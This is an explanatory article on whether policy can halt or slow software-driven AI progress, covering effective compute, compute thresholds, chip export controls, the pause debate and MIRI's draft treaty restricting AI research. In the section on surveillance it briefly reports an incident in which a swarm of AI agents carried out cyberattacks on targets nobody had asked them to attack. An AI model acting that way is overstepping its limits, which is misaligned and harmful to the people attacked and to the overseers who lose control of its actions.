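# Can governance halt software-driven progress in AI, and what else could buy time?

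## Software progress without new hardware, and what it means to buy time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve partly because developers run them on more and faster chips, and partly because researchers find better ways to use the chips they already have. Governments have acted mostly on the chips. They license exports of the most advanced ones and attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. But even if new AI hardware were completely frozen, researchers could keep improving the software, and the existing machines would produce more capable systems year after year. That makes it harder to give more time to safety research, which tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend and to contain the harm when they don't. Researchers and policy analysts disagree about whether policy can stop or slow software progress, and about what else might help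 if it can't.

### Compute, algorithms and data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, attributes progress in the most capable ("frontier") models to three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is computing power, measured either as the total number of operations a computation takes or as the capacity of the hardware available. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms are the design of the model, the training procedure and the code that carries both out. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns, some of which developers now generate artificially.

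Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add human talent to the list. One of their examples is relevant to a hardware freeze because the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, had roughly the same amounts of data and compute as earlier researchers.

Developers train a model in two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and a program adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for example by giving it more examples from one field, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs less compute but a lot of human labour. Inference means running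 the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

For most of the past decade, larger training runs brought most of the gains. More recently, developers have got more out of post-training and inference, largely by having models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses extra computation on every question. A law that counts only the operations in a training run leaves out that extra computation.

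### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods, software or the use of data that lets a given amount of compute yield more capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measure it by the compute it saves: one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same test result with half the compute. That puts hardware and software on a single scale, effective compute:

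E = A × C

Here C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some starting year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute in the largest experiments grew about 300,000-fold and image-recognition algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, for a combined increase of about 7.5 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown called this figure only "somewhat defensible", since nobody knew how well image recognition represented the rest of AI.

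Suppose a government holds every training run to 10²⁶ FLOP while researchers triple A each year. Tripling keeps the arithmetic easy and is within the range of two- to sixfold yearly growth given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Years after the freeze | A | C (FLOP) | E = A × C | FLOP needed to match the year-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
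| 2 | 9 | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 27 | 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

In two years, effective compute grows ninefold without anyone running a larger computation. The last column shows the compute that a developer who is behind would need to match the original model. Researchers call the yearly fall in this requirement catch-up algorithmic progress. It matters for any law that sets a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as imposing requirements on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the third year of the example, a developer could match the original model while staying under that threshold.

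Some of the formula's simplifications matter for a freeze. One is that it treats A and C as independent, which they are not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a stricter level. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed, as a function of C rather than a constant. If they are right, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from running them on more hardware, and a freeze on C would also hold back some of the growth in A. However, their models had fewer than 30 million adjustable weights, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation.

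*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, relies on effective compute but also lists the concept's defects. One is that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than they create new ones, and a single number for E doesn't show the difference.

The LessWrong forum post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a new method makes future operations worth more but does nothing for a model that has already been trained. To benefit, a developer has to use fresh compute. Frozen hardware still provides this, because a fixed stock of chips can perform the same number of operations every month, so the running total keeps rising even when nobody adds a chip.

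### What counts as a software improvement

A better architecture changes the structure of the model. An LSTM processes text one word after another, while a transformer uses an "attention" mechanism to work out which other words in a passage bear on the meaning of each one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for the largest share of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

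Training methods can improve without changing the model's structure. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable weight for each small piece of text, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. A rule from 2020 favoured larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that, for frontier models of the time, the new rule cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four.

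More efficient code does the same mathematics with less waste. FlashAttention, a program for the attention step in transformers, runs faster because it moves less data between a chip's slow and fast memory. It reduces time on the chip but not the number of operations, so it raises A only when C stands for hardware capacity.

Software progress also comes from better ways of using a finished model. General-purpose models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Developers also write "scaffolding", software around the model that gives it a memory, a web browser or a way to plan. Ho and colleagues don't measure these improvements, so their estimates cover only part of software progress.

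A new model usually combines several such changes. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

### Why governments reached for hardware first

Sastry and colleagues set out the case for controlling AI through hardware. A large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so governments can withhold them, and regulators can count them and measure their speed. A few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits. Ideas have none of these properties. Someone who learns a better training method does not deprive its inventor of it, and the method is easy to copy, whether it travels as a published paper, as a file or in the head of an engineer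 who changes employer.

Better methods make any given capability cheaper for everyone, which would seem to undermine the case for governing AI through compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) accept this up to a point in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. They argue that as long as larger training runs still produce more capable models, the most capable ones will come from the few organisations with the most compute, and a government can govern those organisations through their chips. This argument does not extend to narrow systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A compute limit low enough to cover a dangerous system of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

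Lawmakers have largely followed this reasoning. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required American developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that foreign customers use remotely. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of chip speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. The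 same rule rescinded an earlier regulation that the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also removed a control on certain advanced models' weights, which are files rather than hardware.

Chips are easier to trace than ideas, but tracing them is still difficult. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Developers have also become better at spreading a training run over several data centres, so they depend less on one large, visible site.

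### Four aims behind the phrase "buying time"

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the means to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, objects that "pace" is vague and could cover many policies. "Buying time" is vague too, because people use it for at least four different aims, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

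**Halting progress** means that the most capable models stop improving for a set period or until some condition is met. In the formula, E stays constant. The time bought is the length of the halt, minus any time lost if developers catch up quickly afterwards. Freezing C does not halt progress if A keeps growing. A ban on training is not quite enough either. The strictest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, would make companies spend all their compute on serving customers with existing models, but the group concedes that people would still find cheaper ways to run those models.

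**Slowing progress** lets improvement continue at a lower rate. If A triples every two years instead of every year, the ninefold gain in the example takes four years instead of two, so the slowdown buys two years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan of this sort, also from AI Futures Project, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) until 2040, on the assumption that people can't prevent it. AI Futures Project argues that delay is more valuable late in the process, when more capable AI systems can help with the safety work.

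**Delaying a particular dangerous capability** is a narrower goal. A government might care less about the overall pace than about, say, a model's ability to help someone design a virus. The time gained is the gap between when that capability would have appeared and when it does, and it is useful only if somebody uses it to develop the matching defence. Catch-up progress means there are two dates to push back, the day the leading developer has the capability and the later day when many others can afford it. Fist and colleagues take this approach when they propose thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. They think that AI could still improve much faster under such a regime than it does today.

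**Getting more safety work done in the same time** means that safety researchers have finished more when the dangerous system arrives, though it arrives no later. If a company raised the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%, its safety researchers could run in one month the computations that would otherwise have taken five. AI systems may also do some of the work. Fist and colleagues report a project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. This was a single project, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, so more safety compute may also bring the dangerous system sooner.

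### Four positions and the facts that divide them

Some people think governments cannot halt software progress. Others think governments could halt it if they restricted the research itself as well as the chips. AI Futures Project takes a middle position, that regulation could slow AI research inside the leading companies. Fist and colleagues propose that governments prepare and build defences now, without a general slowdown.

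The disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept and for what benefits, but much of it is about facts. How quickly do better algorithms make a limit on hardware less effective? How much computing power does the search for better algorithms require, and would a shortage of chips therefore slow it? What could a government do, given constitutions, existing statutes and earlier attempts to restrict research? If a slowdown took hold, how many months would it provide, and could safety researchers make use of them?

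## The case that software progress cannot be halted

Ideas are harder to control than chips, and some people conclude from this that governments cannot halt software progress at all. People tend to conflate two claims here, although evidence for one often doesn't support the other. The first is that a halt is infeasible, because governments would fail however hard they tried. The second is that a halt is undesirable, because its drawbacks would be too great or because the means of enforcing it would be worse than the danger.

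The argument that a halt is infeasible has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ideas copy freely, and nobody can recall one that has spread.
2. Many useful experiments in AI are small.
3. Many people in many countries are able to run them.
4. Each advance lowers the amount of hardware that the next developer needs.
5. Therefore a halt that was meant to last would in the end have to reach ordinary computers.

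Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, makes most of this case. He considers AI that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. From an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, he reckons that developers will eventually be able to train such a system with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023 and is a small fraction of what the largest training runs now use. He adds that the finished system might run on a consumer device, since a brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and consumes 12 watts. The brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, but not when anyone will learn to match it on a chip.

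Barnett also writes that algorithmic progress "seems mostly sustained by small-scale endeavors", such as experiments inside AI companies and insights that researchers post online. He does not measure this, and Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against it: the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A researcher who could run only small experiments might therefore have underrated the transformer, the most important method of the period.

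Barnett compares countries that would break a ban on AI to tax havens. Governments share an interest in a minimum tax on capital, yet havens persist because any country that undercuts the rest attracts money. He thinks the reward for breaking a ban on AI would be far larger. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) describes how labs and researchers might evade a ban. Illegal labs in countries with a ban would rent computers in countries without one, and the least cautious researchers would take remote jobs with foreign employers. Legal labs would look for gaps in the definitions, for example by building a model that has fewer adjustable weights than the law allows but uses them more efficiently.

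Part of Barnett's case depends on hardware getting cheaper. He calculates that if an international ban raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000%, ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase within a decade. A true hardware freeze would prevent that, and all further progress would have to come from better algorithms. Barnett thinks algorithms improve faster than hardware anyway, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months.

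### Never halting and never slowing

These premises give much more support to the claim that nobody can permanently halt software progress than to the claim that nobody can slow it. Progress continues as long as somebody keeps finding improvements, however slowly. The improvements accumulate, and the amount of hardware needed eventually falls below any limit that a government can enforce, unless they run out first.

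Progress would be impossible to slow only if researchers beyond the law's reach replaced all the work that others stopped doing. Nearly all useful experiments would have to be small, and scattered individuals would have to make discoveries as fast as companies that own most of the chips. Because copying is easy, governments cannot withdraw a published method such as the transformer. But nobody can copy a method that hasn't been discovered, so if the leading companies discover less, everyone else has less to copy. A ban that cut the rate of progress by nine-tenths would not halt it, but would make ten years of progress take a hundred.

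Neither Barnett nor Belrose makes the stronger claim that regulation is powerless. When Belrose imagines a pause that covers only some countries, she assumes that AI elsewhere would improve "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace". Barnett limits his argument to bans with no fixed end and says he is quite uncertain about the merits of a brief pause. He also puts the chance that legal restrictions will hold back the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

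### The surveillance objection

People usually associate Belrose and Barnett with an objection about how a lasting ban would be enforced if it had to cover ordinary computers. Barnett argues that because every country would have a reason to defect, a long ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against states that refused to join. As training became cheap, that government would have to watch individuals as well as states. He says stopping algorithmic progress would take "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and police who suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He concludes, with stated uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. To illustrate, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send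 a continuous feed to monitoring stations.

Barnett points out that one can take this as an argument that an indefinite pause is infeasible or as a statement of how bad the attempt would be. Belrose holds both views and calls her opposition "disjunctive". She thinks governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that works, and that enforcing one would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny".

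A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule, so campaigning for a pause adds little to the risk of tyranny. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and that he saw no reason to think a totalitarian outcome extremely unlikely. If the commenter is right, the objection is mostly about feasibility, because the ban would lapse once enforcement became too intrusive and the world would keep whatever time it had gained.

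How much enforcement is too much also depends on the danger. Barnett agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality. That reason is weaker now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the incident hardly proves that catastrophe is imminent, but it is the kind of evidence about real systems that Barnett found missing.

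### Stopping the research before home computers matter

One reply to the surveillance objection is that governments could keep home computers from ever becoming dangerous. Dangerous training would come within reach of a laptop through research that reduces the computation it needs. If governments stopped most of that research early enough, and also stopped chips from becoming more efficient, they could regulate large laboratories and expensive chips instead of having to give up or monitor everyone. For instance, they could require AI chips above a certain price to run only programs with an approved digital signature, as iPhones and game consoles already do, and leave ordinary computers alone.

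The objection is that this only moves the policing from computers to research. If useful experiments can run on small machines, officials would have to suppress the experiments, or at least the papers that report them, which would raise Barnett's worry about free speech again. That worry is less serious if progress needs industrial budgets, because the ban would then fall mainly on companies, and governments could enforce it with licences and inspections. They might also forbid a paper announcing a technique that halves the cost of training, while leaving the rest of computer science free. This would still be censorship of research, but it wouldn't require surveillance in people's homes.

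Nuclear research is a partial parallel, since physicists can publish work on new lasers even though some lasers might one day help enrich uranium. But few people want to improve nuclear weapons in their spare time, and many would want to keep improving AI, which is interesting and potentially very profitable. Theoretical work might also produce a much more efficient way to build AI, with little need for large experiments until the end. A ban on industrial research would do little to prevent that, and governments would lose the warning they now get from new products and demonstrations. The signature rule would also become harder to maintain, because chips that are good at the mathematics of AI are also useful for film rendering and scientific computing, and regulators would have to cover more of these machines as algorithms improved.

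So the reply holds as long as progress depends on organised, expensive research, in which case a ban could last for decades without general surveillance. The reply fails if a few people with modest equipment can make the decisive discoveries, which nobody can rule out in advance.

### Technologies that societies have held back

Critics of the surveillance objection also point to technologies that societies have restrained without a police state. Barnett himself notes that many countries have banned human cloning and heritable gene editing. Building a nuclear power plant is legal in the United States, but American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, which he attributes partly to regulators who kept tightening the rules.

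Critics also suggest a reason such restraint can spread beyond the country that imposes it. Research needs money, skilled people and the prospect of profit, and when regulation removes these in the leading country, the work often shrinks instead of moving abroad. Algorithmic progress would then slow by itself as investors and researchers turned to other things.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects much the same and dreads it. This post on the LessWrong forum treats investment as the main short-term force behind AI and argues that once the momentum is gone, restarting it will be difficult, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This makes a pause undesirable precisely because it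 is feasible. It is also hard to square with Belrose's prediction that research would go underground or abroad. If the field depends so heavily on investment, small experiments by scattered enthusiasts are not what drives it.

The precedents refute the idea that every long restraint on a technology needs a police state, but they give much less reason to think that a ban on AI research would hold. They cover about half a century, whereas Barnett's argument is about indefinite bans. AI research is easier to do remotely than genetics or nuclear engineering, and anyone can send the results across a border in minutes. The temptation to break a ban is also greater. A country that builds a nuclear plant gets electricity, whereas Barnett thinks a country that broke a ban on advanced AI might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Restraint on cloning also rests on a widespread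 feeling that people shouldn't do it, and AI development carries no comparable stigma.

### People who accept the danger and still reject a stop

The best-known recent statement against a full stop is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks the danger is serious, but he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first; AI has great benefits, including in medicine and the reduction of poverty; and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

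The benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely are reasons to think a stop is undesirable, but they don't affect whether governments could achieve one. The point about authoritarian states is also mainly a reason not to stop alone. It would make a joint stop infeasible only if those states would refuse to join or would cheat undetected, and Amodei doesn't argue that they would when he gives his reasons. He also doesn't mention small experiments or the spread of ideas there. His statement therefore adds little to the argument that software progress in particular is impossible to halt.

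Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to resolve this ambiguity by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei thinks even such a pause would be bad, his other two reasons have to be enough by themselves. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would notice that it couldn't. Amodei also runs a business that sells the technology, which is another reason to want that explanation.

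Amodei thinks progress can be slowed. In his September essay he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

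Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about both feasibility and desirability. Writing for AI Futures Project the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allows. Under this plan, governments would learn whether a joint halt is feasible by attempting one.

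Others reject a stop only because they think it is infeasible. Amir (2026), in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, calls the fear that AI may outpace the institutions meant to govern it "legitimate". But he argues that even a conditional slowdown, covering only the most capable systems and the few actors able to build them, requires each government to slow down now without being able to confirm that its rivals have done the same. Inspectors cannot examine an AI model the way they can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

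Amir's conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. He notes that within a year of tighter American chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips for Huawei that the controls were meant to prevent. He also recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems. He writes that "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented". In both cases, though, one government acted alone against a capability that already existed elsewhere. The cases show how one country's restrictions can fail to contain a capability, but they provide little evidence about whether several countries could jointly hold back discoveries that nobody has yet made.

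Not everyone at Anthropic shares Amodei's view that a stop is undesirable. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works there but speaks only for himself, thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a great deal, even after accounting for delayed benefits. He has doubts about which kinds of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic, and thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

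## The case for restricting AI research by international agreement

Some people who accept that ideas spread easily still think governments could stop software progress if they restricted research as well as chips. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on each. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. One of the paper's four authors, Peter Barnett, is a different person from Matthew Barnett, whose essay on indefinite pauses argues much of the opposite case.

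The authors think that AI systems much more capable than people could permanently take control from humanity, that this would plausibly end in extinction, and that developers are not on course to prevent it. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Because they think nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, they would stop well before the likely danger point. People who put the risk much lower will find the plan disproportionate, but can still ask whether it would work.

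### Limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead the agreement and initially make up its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. The draft's training rules depend on the amount of computation:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
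| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same exception |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The limit is this low partly because algorithms may improve despite the ban. People could keep using existing models, many of which can't be recalled because developers have released their weights. A separate limit on further training is meant to keep people from upgrading these models much.

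A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would give the Technical Body its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. The Technical Body could still pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities.

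None of this helps if people can train models on chips that nobody knows about. The draft therefore requires owners of any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it at a declared site that inspectors can visit. They would still own the chips and could use them for permitted work. A developer with 16 H100s would need, on optimistic assumptions, about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, undeclared cluster could run modest experiments but would struggle to train a large model.

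The draft gives governments 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared sites. That looks too short, since the timetable in the draft's own appendix allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. The authors expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be easy to find and those below 100 to be quite difficult.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This is feasible because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. At the sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption or repeat some of the declared computations to check the results. They could also require slow connections between groups of chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them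 off.

Members could use trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware, whether or not the target country has joined. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

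### Why the authors would also restrict research

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They make an exception for AI research because they think continuing it would defeat the rules on chips, and they describe three ways it could.

Catch-up progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a job that now takes 16 H100s would take less than one after three years. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers once those became dangerous, and they think trying would be morally undesirable. They would restrict research partly to avoid the mass surveillance that Matthew Barnett expects from a long pause.

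Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If gains were steady, officials would see compute limits becoming less effective and could lower them in time, but another invention on that scale might give them no warning. The danger is somewhat smaller if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer saves less compute in small models, because a similar invention might then do less for someone with a few hidden chips.

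The remaining danger is that something other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, turns out to work. The authors mention brain-inspired AI and "good old-fashioned AI", in which people write explicit rules for a program to follow. They expect such approaches to need far less computing power, in which case limits on chips would hardly affect them. This is the most speculative of their reasons, since they name no rival approach that is close to succeeding. A ban on research is also least suited to preventing this danger, because officials wouldn't know which approach to ban.

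In a follow-up post on covert projects, MIRI is pessimistic that a shortage of chips would slow research enough by itself, even though researchers have to test their ideas. The post cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations had taken less than 10²² FLOP of experiments. Anyone could run experiments of that size under the draft's chip rules.

### What the ban would cover

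Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods of training one model across many scattered sites, which could let a developer avoid monitored sites, as well as the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them.

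Research on a particular application stays legal as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

The Research Controls division, an international office within the Technical Body, would divide restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "Controlled" research, but their government would monitor it and make it available for review. "Banned" research would have to stop, and members would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover all these kinds of help so that, if a company in one country employed someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each government would be responsible for its part.

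Each member country would have a representative in the division. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling or ask it to move the boundary. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General could extend the ban immediately, but the extension would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting extension, even one covering a technique that its own companies had just discovered.

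The wording leaves much to these officials' judgment. The report gives no figure for "significantly" or "dramatically", and MIRI acknowledged soon after publication that it did not yet have a good operational definition of restricted research. It is also unclear how far the ban covers methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. The draft's definition of frontier AI methods excludes prompting, but the commentary calls for a ban on better algorithms for inference as well as training. If step-by-step prompting and scaffolding stayed legal, software progress would continue on models that everyone is allowed to run.

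### A medical project under the rules

Suppose a hospital laboratory trains a model to find tumours in scans and discovers a method that halves the computation. Although the purpose is medical, the ruling would probably depend on what else the method can do. If it works only because of something peculiar to scans, such as the fact that most of each image shows healthy tissue, it would not help anyone build a general-purpose system, and the laboratory could continue and publish.

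If the method is a better optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the weights), it might work just as well for chatbots. It could then count as an improvement in training general-purpose AI, unless officials thought halving the compute was not a dramatic enough saving. The laboratory could ask the Research Controls division, but its officials might not know either. The obvious way to find out is to try the optimiser on a general-purpose model, but that experiment might be restricted research.

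The laboratory needs no permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP, although research into a banned method remains illegal at any scale. Above 10²² FLOP, it has to submit its code, and inspectors would find that its optimiser is not on the whitelist. The Technical Body can exempt medical technology from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the draft leaves open whether an exempt project may use an unlisted technique. If it may not, the laboratory has to wait until officials add the optimiser to the list, and developers of general-purpose models could then use it too.

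Under a Controlled ruling, the laboratory could continue its work with supervision, but a Banned ruling would require it to stop and keep the method out of papers and lectures. The draft provides secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, so reporting the method would not imply wrongdoing. Still, patients would wait longer for a cheaper diagnostic tool, and the researchers would remember how the method works.

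### How inspectors would look for secret research

Each government would want to know that its rivals had really stopped. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the report came out, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban a weak point of the plan and described the methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

Inspectors would start by working out whom to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research. They counted about 2,700 named contributors to six well-known models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Broader definitions give much larger numbers, since about 70,000 people attend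 the top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A list that starts from the makers of today's language models would miss people who learn the field later and anyone working on a completely different approach.

MIRI's post includes a rough guess at what monitoring a small group of researchers could achieve. If the 500 most important researchers left frontier work, algorithmic progress might fall to about a third of its current rate. Progress would slow greatly but not halt. If algorithms now become three times as efficient every year, the same gain would then take three years.

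American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do similar work, and would track where they work. The interviewee's own government could supervise the conversation to prevent misconduct, which is a reasonable protection for the researcher. But if that government is running a secret programme, few people will reveal it in front of its officials. Employment records could help officials notice that a well-known expert has disappeared from public life, but officials would learn much less from them about someone who keeps an ordinary job and does the forbidden work on the side.

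The two countries would also place auditors in selected organisations. For example, if OpenAI stopped developing new models and only built products from existing ones, auditors could check that its staff were doing only that. Each American nuclear plant already has two resident government inspectors. Auditors would have to be expert enough to tell a product improvement from a research result, and they could only visit organisations that somebody had identified.

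Whistleblowers might reveal other secret projects. The draft forbids retaliation against them and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. Members would offer them and their families asylum. The authors expect that some people inside a secret project would fear superintelligence and want to report it. But a government can choose staff who don't share that fear, or keep their families where it can punish them, and a team of five has few potential informants.

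Intelligence agencies would continue to use satellites, intercepted communications and their own sources. Scher and colleagues think a determined agency would probably notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips. They concede that work on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Satellite images wouldn't distinguish the office of such a small project from any other office.

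When a government suspects a particular site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so while its only members are the United States and China, either can block an inspection of its own territory. Doing so would look suspicious and might lead to sanctions or worse, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

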